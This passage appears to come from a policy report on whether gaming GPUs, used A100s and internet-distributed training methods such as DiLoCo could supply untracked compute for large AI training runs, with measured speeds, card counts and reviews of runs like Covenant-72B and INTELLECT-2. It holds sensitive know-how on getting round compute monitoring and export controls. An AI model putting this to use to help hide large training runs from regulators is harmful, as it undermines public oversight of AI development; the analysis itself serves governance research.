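Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, is less of a handicap. Schultheis and Alistarh list 1 terabyte per second for the RTX 4090 and 3.3 for the H100. But the H100 also calculates six times as fast, so it needs about 300 operations per byte read to stay busy, while the RTX 4090 needs only 165. Training usually provides enough operations for both chips, because it puts thousands of tokens through each weight after reading it once. With 8-bit arithmetic, both chips need twice as many operations per byte, because their rated speed doubles but their memory gets no faster.

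### Three ways to divide the work

The way the operator divides the training work determines how much the links between cards matter. The following figures assume that 47 RTX 4090s, running at half their rated speed, train the 70-billion-weight model, which has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the group processes about 9,200 tokens a second.

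*Data parallelism* means training several copies of the model on different text and averaging their gradients after every step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy has to receive almost two numbers per weight to do this, however many copies there are. For 70 billion weights in 16-bit format, that is 280 GB per step, or 6 GB for each of the 47 cards. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP with 16 million tokens per step has 5.8 seconds for each step. In that time, a server with eight cards would have to receive 48 GB, which takes 38 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet and about 4 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Data parallelism therefore works between servers on a good network, but on an ordinary office network it works only if the copies average their results much less often, as in low-communication training.

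*Pipeline parallelism* gives each card a few consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. A card passes on only the output of its last layer, about 16 kilobytes per token, and later receives gradients of the same size. At 9,200 tokens a second, that is 150 megabytes a second in each direction. The RTX 4090's version of PCIe, the standard slot that connects a graphics card to a computer, can carry about 200 times as much. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link is easily fast enough, but a 1-gigabit link is slightly too slow. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) explain why pipelines suit large models especially well. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the computation for a batch grows about eightfold in their simplified model, but the traffic grows only fourfold. When they connected V100s at 500 megabits per second, the cards were busy 18% of the time with the layers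 of a small 2018 language model and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's.

The weakness of a pipeline is that its cards are idle for part of each training step. The last card waits until the first piece of text has passed through all the others, and the first card runs out of work before the last one finishes. With S cards in line and M pieces of text per step, each card is idle for (S − 1)/(M + S − 1) of the time. Eight cards are idle 64% of the time with four pieces per step and 7% of the time with 100.

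*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across all the cards, so that they work on the same tokens at once. The cards have to add up their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Over 80 layers, each card receives about 10 megabytes per token, roughly 320 times as much as in the pipeline. At 9,200 tokens a second, that would be 97 GB per second for each card, three times what the RTX 4090's slot can carry. An operator could cut the traffic to about 14 GB per second by splitting layers only across the eight cards in each server and joining six servers in a pipeline, but measurements on gaming cards show that this is still too much.

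*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on RTX 5090s. The RTX 5090's slot has a theoretical limit of 64 GB per second in each direction, twice that of the RTX 4090. But Nvidia's software blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so data has to go through the computer's main memory. When all eight cards in a server added up their results, the effective speed was under 15 GB per second, rising to 27 after the team modified the driver. Between three servers on a 400-gigabit network, which is far faster than ordinary Ethernet, the speed rose from 9 to 20 GB per second after a similar change. Even at the best of these speeds, cards using tensor parallelism would spend a large part of their time transferring data.

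Pipeline parallelism therefore works over ordinary PCIe and Ethernet, data parallelism needs a good network, and tensor parallelism is impractical. Engineers who train on gaming cards have reached the same view. The Puro-2B team used only data and pipeline parallelism, and the RoundPipe team calls tensor parallelism over PCIe impractically slow.

Older software often used methods that suited such hardware poorly. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) tested a method that splits the weights across all cards and collects them again for each layer. This slowed fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model fivefold on A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and thirteenfold on RTX 4090s. Better software has since recovered much of the loss. On four RTX 4090s, Schultheis and Alistarh raised the training speed of a 14-billion-weight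 model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens a second just by changing how the cards copy data to each other. The same change made little difference on four L40S cards, which can exchange data directly.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, suit gaming cards less well. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion of them per token. At 16 bytes per weight, it needs about 157 cards of 24 GB, over three times as many as the 70-billion-weight model, but does less than a third of the calculation per token. Each card therefore does much less calculation relative to the traffic it causes.

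### Slow cards and failures

A data centre usually fills a cluster with identical chips, but a pool of gaming cards bought from many sellers would be mixed. In a simple pipeline where each card does an equal share of the work, the slowest card limits the speed of all the others. One RTX 4060, rated at 30 teraFLOP/s, would leave the RTX 4090s in the same pipeline idle more than 80% of the time.

Software can avoid most of this by sending more work to faster cards. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this on rented cloud machines with 400 T4s, a small Nvidia data-centre chip, and 56 A100s. On a standard model, the T4s alone processed 8.8 samples a second, the A100s alone 8.0, and both together 13.4, about a fifth less than the sum of their separate speeds. The slow network caused a larger loss. Without network delay, the T4s would have processed 19.3 samples a second and the A100s 25.1, so the A100s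 ran at only 32% of their potential speed.

Most training software stops every card when one fails. Sun and colleagues cite a record of about 12 hours between failures for a thousand A100s, and estimate that a pool of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to failures if restarting takes a few minutes. At the same failure rate per card, a pool of 20,000 cards would have a failure every 36 minutes and, with five-minute restarts, lose 14% of its time. Meta's record of chip failures during the training of Llama 3.1 implies a failure only every four hours at that size, and a loss of 2%. Neither record covers gaming cards, and used cards would probably fail more often than new data-centre chips. Matching one H100 on paper also takes six RTX 4090s, so a pool of gaming cards has more cards that can fail.

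A pool can be built to keep working when a card breaks. In the system of Ryabinin and colleagues, other cards with the same layers take over the broken card's work, and if one stage of the pipeline becomes too weak, some cards move to that stage from others. In a simulation based on 32 hours of records of cloud machines dropping out and returning, the pool kept 96% of the best possible speed when cards could move between stages and 83% when they could not.

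### Measured training speeds

The table below gives recent measurements of training speed. The last column is the measured speed divided by the rated speed for the number format used, with totals kept in 32 bits.

| Source | Hardware | Size of model, in weights | Format | TeraFLOP/s per card | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090s | 7–34 billion | 16-bit | 102–116 | 62–70% |
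| Sun and colleagues | 32 A100s | 7–34 billion | 16-bit | 214–221 | 69–71% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090s | 0.5–32 billion | 16-bit | 107–124 | 65–75% |
| Luo and colleagues (Puro-2B) | 24 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | mostly 8-bit | 238 | 73% |
| Luo and colleagues (Puro-2B) | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | mostly 8-bit | 192 | 59% |

Sun and colleagues give a much lower utilisation for the RTX 4090, 35%, because they divide by 330 teraFLOP/s, the card's rating with 16-bit totals. Their training used 32-bit totals. The gaming cards' utilisation was almost as high as the A100s' when measured against the rating with 32-bit totals, although one A100 did the work of about two RTX 4090s.

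Luo and colleagues report an even better result for gaming cards. Using RoundPipe, a server with eight RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of a server with eight A800s running other software. However, the researchers made every system recalculate its activations, which the A800 can often avoid because it has 80 GB of memory, so the comparison probably understates the A800's speed. The result of Sun and colleagues is the safer guide because they let each system use its best settings.

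The Puro-2B run shows that gaming cards can pretrain a real model. It took 17.6 days and about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, on the team's tests. A 10^25 FLOP run would need about 600 times as much computation. Speed per card also fell by 19% when the team went from 24 cards to 96, even though the cluster had a much better network than ordinary Ethernet.

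Recent benchmarks of the V100 are scarce. The card lacks 8-bit circuits and does not support bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values and that developers now prefer. It has to use the older 16-bit format instead. Sun and colleagues note that numbers in that format easily become too large or too small to represent. The V100's 125 teraFLOP/s is therefore harder to use than the same rating on a newer card.

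### How many cards a training run needs

A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs 1.16 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At 25% utilisation, an RTX 4090 delivers about 41 teraFLOP/s, so the run would take about 28,000 cards. The measurements above suggest that 25% is too low for a small, well-connected pool, though it may be about right for a large one.

The upper end of the range is the 70% utilisation that Sun and colleagues reached with 64 cards. The lower end is 22%, which is the utilisation if a slow network cuts the cards to 32% of the speed they would otherwise reach, as it did to the A100s in the cloud test.

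A value for a large pool with a good network has to allow for idle time in the pipeline. Only one card can work on a given piece of text at a time, unless the cards use tensor parallelism. Sun and colleagues cut each text into as many as 16 slices to get more pieces. With 512-token pieces, a step of 16 million tokens has about 31,000 of them. For a pool of N cards, the idle-time formula then gives an idle share of roughly N/(N + 31,000), whether the cards form a few long pipelines or many short ones. With 17,500 cards, that share is 36%. The largest model in the benchmark ran at 62% of the rating with almost no idle time of this kind, so the pool would run at about 40% of its rating.

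| Training run, in FLOP | RTX 4090s at 70% | At 40% | At 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 17,500 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 175,000 | 320,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | 4.8 million |

The last row is an extrapolation to the largest runs of late 2026. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the largest run known in November 2024 at roughly 10^26 FLOP and use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year.

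The lower two rows are too optimistic, because the idle share rises with the number of cards. At 175,000 cards, the formula gives an idle share of 85%. Better schedules can reduce this, but with 31,000 pieces no more than 31,000 cards can be busy at any moment, and the other 144,000 would add nothing. An operator could use more tokens per step, which works to some extent in large runs, but beyond a certain size, bigger steps stop making the model learn faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph name this as one of the basic limits on large training runs. Cutting the text into smaller pieces makes each card's arithmetic less efficient.

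Data-centre chips reach the same limit only in much larger runs. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Tensor parallelism lets eight of them share a piece of text, so they count as only about 3,700 units, and the idle share is about 10%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run on present data-centre hardware, moving data starts to reduce utilisation noticeably only at around 10^28 FLOP. By the calculation above, gaming cards would reach that point between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has published a test near this size, so the exact point is uncertain, but the gap is probably at least a factor of 100.

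This changes what the earlier supply estimate means. In the central case, one project obtained 350,000 gaming cards with at least 16 GB, equal to 31,000 H100e on paper. At 40% utilisation, those cards would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days, but in a single conventional run most of them would be idle. A project training a model with 10^25 FLOP would need at most a tenth as many cards and could choose the fastest. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 13,800 RTX 5090s, or between 1% and 2% of those in use.

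### Older accelerators and newer gaming cards

An A100 is slower than the newest data-centre chips but was built for the same kind of work. The next table compares the older accelerators with gaming cards. Link speeds are totals for both directions, and those for the V100, A100 and H100 apply to the versions Nvidia made for servers with built-in fast links. The last column assumes 40% utilisation for every chip.

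| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link between chips | Chips that hold 70 billion weights | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 GB/s | 35 | 23,000 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 14 | 9,300 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 47 | 17,500 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 35 | 13,800 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 14 | 2,900 |

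On these figures, an RTX 5090 has about two thirds of an A100's speed for 16-bit training. It can make up the difference with 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 lacks. In the 24-card Puro-2B run, each RTX 5090 delivered more operations per second than an A100 did in Sun and colleagues' benchmark. For a model that fits on a few cards, the RTX 5090 is at least as good as the A100.

The A100 works better than gaming cards in a large pool because it can use tensor parallelism. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) combined all three kinds of parallelism on up to 3,072 A100s. Speed per chip rose as the models and the cluster grew together, whereas it fell when the Puro-2B team went from 24 to 96 RTX 5090s. The tests are not strictly comparable, because the Puro-2B team kept the model and the number of tokens per step the same. But the A100 result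 shows that several thousand older chips can work together efficiently, which no published test has shown for gaming cards.

The central supply estimate for older accelerators was 60,000 H100e, equal to about 190,000 A100s. In groups of eight, they would form some 23,000 units, which the idle-time formula predicts would be idle 43% of the time. Starting from the 70% utilisation measured on A100s, that leaves about 40%, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Reaching that total would require all the chips to be A100s with fast links, a first-rate network and space in one place, which would be hard to arrange with second-hand equipment. Still, the calculation suggests that older accelerators are a larger share of the useful untracked tail than their H100e figure indicates. It also supports treating V100s separately, because although they have fast links, a run takes more of them than of RTX 4090s,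 and they work only with the older number format.

Price used to be a strong argument for gaming cards. In October 2024, a new server with eight RTX 4090s cost a fifth as much as a new one with eight A100s, and Sun and colleagues calculated that it gave 2.5 times as much training per dollar. But if a used A100 now costs $2,400 to $3,600, as the resale trend implies, it costs 1.2 to 1.8 times the RTX 4090's $2,000 and does twice the work, so it gives more training per dollar. The IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards, but that estimate is for current chips and does not settle how a used A100 compares with an RTX 4090.

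### Fine-tuning and generating text

The calculations so far concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Small-memory cards suit the later uses of a model better.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Changing all the weights takes the same 16 bytes for each, but the work may take hours instead of months. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. The share it solved without worked examples rose from 6% to about 36%. A method called LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so only these need gradients and running averages. With RoundPipe, a single server with eight RTX 4090s, which monitoring based on large clusters would not detect, could fine-tune Qwen3-235B in this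 way, though it also used at least 500 GB of ordinary memory.

Generating text takes even less memory because it needs no gradients, master copies or running averages. The 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB in 16-bit format, which fits on six RTX 4090s, or 35 GB in 4-bit format, which fits on two. Each group of cards can answer requests without exchanging data with other groups, so the pool can grow without the idle time that limits pretraining.

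An RTX 4090 also compares better with an H100 when generating a single answer, at about a third of its speed instead of a sixth. A card has to read all the model's weights to write each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 GB, which an RTX 4090 can read about 70 times a second and an H100 about 235 times. Generating many answers at once produces more tokens per reading, but it takes memory that small cards lack. When a model spans several cards, speed also depends on the links between them. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* tested text generation in 2023 and found A800s far faster than the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. The RTX 3090 was slightly faster than the RTX 4090, although the RTX 4090 calculates more than twice as fast.

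Generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the weights. Developers also train new models on text written by existing ones. Gaming cards could produce the answers or the text, while a much smaller cluster with fast links does the updating. The cards would need new weights from time to time but would not have to take part in every step. A project could therefore use many gaming cards this way even if it could never join them for a single pretraining run.

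## Training runs over the internet: what has been achieved

The calculations so far mostly assume that the cards are in one place on a reasonably good network. Developers have also trained language models, the largest with 72 billion weights, across sites connected only by the internet. These runs are good evidence that training can work over slow links, but most of their computing came from data-centre chips, so they are weak evidence about gaming cards.

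### Fewer and smaller exchanges

In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model exchanges gradients with the others after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 steps to train, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

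DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a method from 2023 that many later runs use in some form. It works in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts the round with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains alone on its own text for *H* steps, which changes its weights to θ_m.
3. Each group calculates Δ_m = θ − θ_m, its total change over the round.
4. The groups send each other these changes and average them.
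5. A second update rule treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to θ, usually with momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

With *H* = 100, sites exchange data once every 100 steps instead of after every step, but this is still too much traffic for a home connection. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 405 billion weights. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits a second between sites. DiLoCo with *H* = 100 needed 2 gigabits a second, over 30 times the home upload speed above.

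Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which sites exchanged changes every 30 steps. Each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

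Developers can also avoid waiting for data by continuing to train while it travels. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a network in which a site begins its next training step before it has downloaded all the results of the previous one.

Lidin and colleagues report that their sites trained for 20 minutes per round, then took 70 seconds to exchange their changes, at no more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These numbers are hard to reconcile. With the compression described above, each site's changes take up about 2 GB, and a site had to download the changes from up to 19 other sites. At 500 megabits a second, that takes ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the speed limit applied to each of a site's eight chips separately. If it applied to the whole site, the chips would have been computing for at most two thirds of the time, not the reported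 94.5%. The method would still work, but the run would be weaker evidence of how well it works over ordinary internet connections.

### What more groups cost

The groups' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and averaging does not fully correct for this. Charles and colleagues measured the effect on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, using one, two, four and eight groups and 30 steps per round. They compared loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. With eight groups, loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two groups, the largest model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

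A 1% difference in loss sounds trivial, but reducing loss takes a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues fitted their results with this formula, where *N* is the number of weights and *M* the number of groups:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one group to eight raises the loss by 2.4%. To get back to the original loss, a developer would need a model 1.28 times as large, trained on 1.28 times as many tokens, which takes 1.28², or about 1.6, times as much compute. Epoch AI reads the same paper as showing a factor of 1.5. The measured losses of the 2.4-billion-weight model alone give a factor of about 1.35, which fits the finding that the loss rises less for larger models.

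Evidence is thin beyond eight groups. Epoch AI extrapolates its factor to 10,000 groups and gets a sixfold overhead, while the fitted formula gives almost ninefold. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 10 billion weights, but with at most four groups. At four groups, the penalty was 0.18% for the smaller model and 0.29% for the larger, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow.

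Low-communication training also reduces idle time in large pools of gaming cards. Idle time depends on how many tokens each step can usefully contain, and Charles and colleagues found that the best number roughly doubles with eight groups instead of one. By the earlier idle-time formula, a pool of 175,000 RTX 4090s would then be idle 74% of the time instead of 85%.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for gaming cards. In DiLoCo, every group has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, a home PC with one 24 GB card could train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights. A larger model needs either many cards at each site or a way to split one model between homes.

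Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, has worked on splitting the model over the internet using pipeline parallelism. Compression errors build up as the outputs pass from layer to layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, avoid this by confining the outputs to a small set of directions, so that far fewer numbers describe them. They report up to 99% compression and say that models trained over links of 80 megabits a second learned as well as models trained in a data centre. The 47-card pipeline in the previous section needed about 1.2 gigabits a second in each direction. A hundredfold reduction would bring that down to 12 megabits a second, which many home connections can handle.

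### The main runs and their hardware

The table lists the main runs up to September 2026. The totals are six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP | Participants and hardware | Gaming cards? | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | No | Below Llama 2 7B on all seven tests |
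| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Very unlikely | Well below Llama 2 7B on most tests |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 machines generating text, one central training cluster | Allowed, number unknown | Slightly above the model it started from |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards | Yes | – |
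| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 sites on average, with at least 8 B200s each | No | About level with K2, a central model of similar size |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Mostly machines run by Pluralis | Some | – |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home cards, cloud servers and rented machines | Some | – |

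INTELLECT-1 came from Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for distributed training. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an earlier test in which the company trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on four servers with eight H100s each. INTELLECT-1 used more servers of the same kind. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks both companies and individuals for providing computing power, but the individuals provided servers with eight H100s, not gaming PCs. In each round, the sites spent about 38 minutes training and 8 minutes exchanging data.

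Nous Research trained its model *Consilience* with a method that exchanges data after every step but sends only the most important part of each update. Every site had to hold the full model, which takes 640 GB at 16 bytes per weight, the memory of eight H100s or about 27 RTX 4090s. An earlier Nous Research run with 15 billion weights used machines from Oracle, Lambda and other cloud companies, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. Nothing suggests that Consilience moved to gaming cards.

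Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with a fifth of the computation, and the centrally trained Llama 2 7B scored 41.7%. The cause of Consilience's low score is unclear, because its data also differed from that of the other models and Lidin and colleagues tested only a version from its first run.

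*Covenant-72B* is the largest and most successful run on the list. Covenant AI let anyone join, paid contributors through a blockchain and used a program to check whether each site's changes improved the model. On average, 24 sites submitted changes in each round, and the program accepted changes from 17 of them. Letting anyone join caused some trouble because participation was lower than planned, and the team had to lengthen its training schedule partway through.

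Covenant-72B beat K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion weights, on three of seven tests and lost on four. K2 used about 15% more computation. These results suggest that any loss of quality from training over the internet was modest, although Lidin and colleagues warn that the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Covenant-72B learned mainly from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text, and good data can mask a loss caused by the training method. The experiments of Charles and colleagues are better evidence about that loss because they changed only the method.

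These results don't carry over directly to gaming cards. Training a model with 72 billion weights takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. Eight B200s, Nvidia's data-centre chips from the generation after the H100, have about 1.4 terabytes in total. A site using RTX 4090s would need 48 cards to reach 1.15 terabytes, with no room left for activations, and would have to train as fast as eight B200s to keep up with the other sites.

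*Node0-7.5B* is the clearest example of training on gaming cards over the internet. Pluralis says that more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards around the world took part. But the training used only 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 1,700 RTX 4090s running at 20% utilisation would complete in about eight hours. Most of the cards must have been much slower, joined only briefly or spent most of their time waiting. The 96 RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B in one place did about ten times as much computation as Node0's 1,700 cards.

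Later Pluralis runs do not fill this gap. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company's runs combine gaming cards in homes with cloud servers and machines from small operators. A snapshot of the company's public dashboard during the Pluralis-8B run shows that Pluralis itself ran 92% of the computing power and contributors supplied 8%. The total was 28,420 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about as much as 29 H100s, so the contributors' share was equal to about 14 RTX 4090s. Utilisation was 20.5%, against 40% for a comparable model on eight H100s in one server. This is a useful measurement of how much efficiency is lost by training over the internet, but it is little help in working out how many gaming cards were involved. The 13-billion-weight run in September 2026 was smaller, and Pluralis describes it as a test of a new version of the system.

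Pluralis trained an earlier model with 8 billion weights using the same approach, known as Protocol Models. Epoch AI lists it among the three largest internet pretraining runs up to December 2025 and estimates that these runs used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the lower figure would imply that the model was trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Pluralis-8B processed a year later, so the estimate may be too high.

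### Mixing fast and slow chips

A pool of leftover hardware would contain many kinds of chips. SWARM, a system from Ryabinin and colleagues, was the early demonstration of training on such a pool, combining T4s and A100s in the tests described earlier. They also used it to train a model over links below 200 megabits a second, on T4s that the cloud provider could withdraw at any time. The model had a billion weights but used each in several layers, so it did as much calculation as a model with about 13 billion. With only 16 GB of memory, the T4 is closer to a gaming GPU than the chips used in most of the runs in the table.

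In the original DiLoCo, every group has to wait for the slowest before each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group keeps training and sends pieces of its weights to a central program. The program can continue once one group has sent its pieces, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more influence to groups that have processed more text.

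The team tested this by training a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens, using eight groups of Google's AI chips from two generations. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when all groups had to wait for each other, and 100% of the time with the new method. The average score on text tests was about the same, at 55.3 with the new method against 54.4. Without the method's short wait, the text score fell to 51.4 and the score on image tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

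The difference between an RTX 4060 and an RTX 4090 is more than fivefold, which is much larger than 18%. The researchers also chose the number of chips in each group to suit the chips' memory. An operator of gaming cards could similarly balance groups by putting more cards in the groups with slow ones, but would first have to get the cards within each group to work together.

The method also limits the damage from failures, because a broken chip stops only its own group. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time. A single group did so 58% of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Douillard and colleagues' rule of thumb is that splitting a pool into *M* groups reduces the loss to that of a pool *M* times smaller. By this rule, splitting the previous section's pool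 of 20,000 gaming cards into eight groups would cut the time lost to failures from 14% to about 2%.

This work is more useful for older accelerators than for gaming cards. Older accelerators already work well in groups of several thousand, and a company or state with A100s in one city and H100s in another could combine them in one training run. The paper lists the use of older chip generations as one of the method's purposes. So far the evidence comes from Google's well-run data centres, and the largest model in the paper has 9 billion weights.

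### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits weak, scattered machines better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately and with much less memory. Training a model with 32 billion weights takes the memory of 22 RTX 4090s, but generating text with it takes only 64 GB plus some working space. Prime Intellect says a machine with four RTX 3090s, which have 96 GB in total, was enough to contribute to INTELLECT-2.

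The run described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba that could already reason through problems in writing. A trusted central cluster held the current weights and sent each new version to the contributors' machines. For every update, these machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming. A program scored the answers, other machines checked that contributors had used the right model, and the cluster updated the weights.

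The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster, or more than four fifths of the total. This ratio was partly deliberate. When all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, there was nothing to learn from comparing them, so the system discarded them and requested more from the contributors.

Slow links mattered less because contributors could work with slightly old weights. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, training on answers from a version four updates old improved the model about as much as training on answers from the current version. During the main run, each new 62 GB version of the weights took 14 minutes on average to reach contributors, at about 590 megabits a second. Over a 100-megabit home connection, it would take 83 minutes. The cluster made a new version about every 22 minutes, so a contributor with that connection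 would be nearly four versions behind before starting to write answers, which is close to the limit of what the team tested.

INTELLECT-2 is still weak evidence that gaming cards can do this work at scale. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name and mention that some machines had a full set of H100s. If that list is nearly complete, contributors averaged dozens of machines each, which suggests rented servers more than home PCs.

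The model also improved very little. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on one set of competition mathematics problems, from 64.8 to 64.9 on another and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the run still gave stronger evidence that the division of labour is feasible than that it is useful. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, in one place.

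Generation probably takes an even larger share of the time in newer forms of reinforcement learning. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* (2026) says it often takes more than 90% when models reason at length or carry out tasks with tools. The company used Macs for generation and a data-centre chip to update the weights. It chose Macs because their processors can use all of the computer's memory, so they can hold larger models than a gaming card can. A project pooling gaming cards would have to split such models between several cards, and would still need a base model that someone else had pretrained.

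### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier model over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that nobody was likely to gather enough computing power to do it this decade. It estimated that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest centralized runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

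Epoch AI's technical argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which exchanged data every 100 steps and used 8-bit compression. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Training it would take 64 times as much computation, because the number of tokens grows too. Exchanging data while training continues would allow about a fourfold increase again. Together, these changes would raise the size of the run from 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. That is large but still well short of the frontier, so the claim that frontier-scale training is feasible depends on further improvements that nobody has yet combined and tested at that size.

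Covenant-72B has since confirmed part of this. Its model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and the sites exchanged data more than three times as often. But it was trained on only slightly more tokens, so the total computation grew eightfold rather than 64-fold.

The growth trend has held up less well. Training compute grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and the report on Covenant-72B in March 2026, about 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the frontier. The earlier trend of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by March and 10^25 by September. The Pluralis runs of May and September 2026 were much smaller than Covenant-72B. With so few runs, a single well-funded project could restore the old trend, but there is no sign in the table that the gap with the frontier is closing. Covenant-72B is about 3,000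 times smaller than the 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that the earlier extrapolation gave for the largest runs of late 2026.

One of Epoch AI's comparisons also looks too favourable. It puts the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and times in the paper by Lidin and colleagues give about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s with all 20 places filled, less than a tenth of Epoch's figure. Each B200 would then be running at about 22% of its 16-bit rating. The 94.5% in the paper is the share of time the chips spent computing, not their speed while doing so.

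Epoch AI's main conclusion, that internet runs will not catch up this decade, seems more likely to be right after the results of 2026. It applies even more strongly to gaming cards. Node0-7.5B used almost 300 times less computation than Covenant-72B and about 6,000 times less than the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law.

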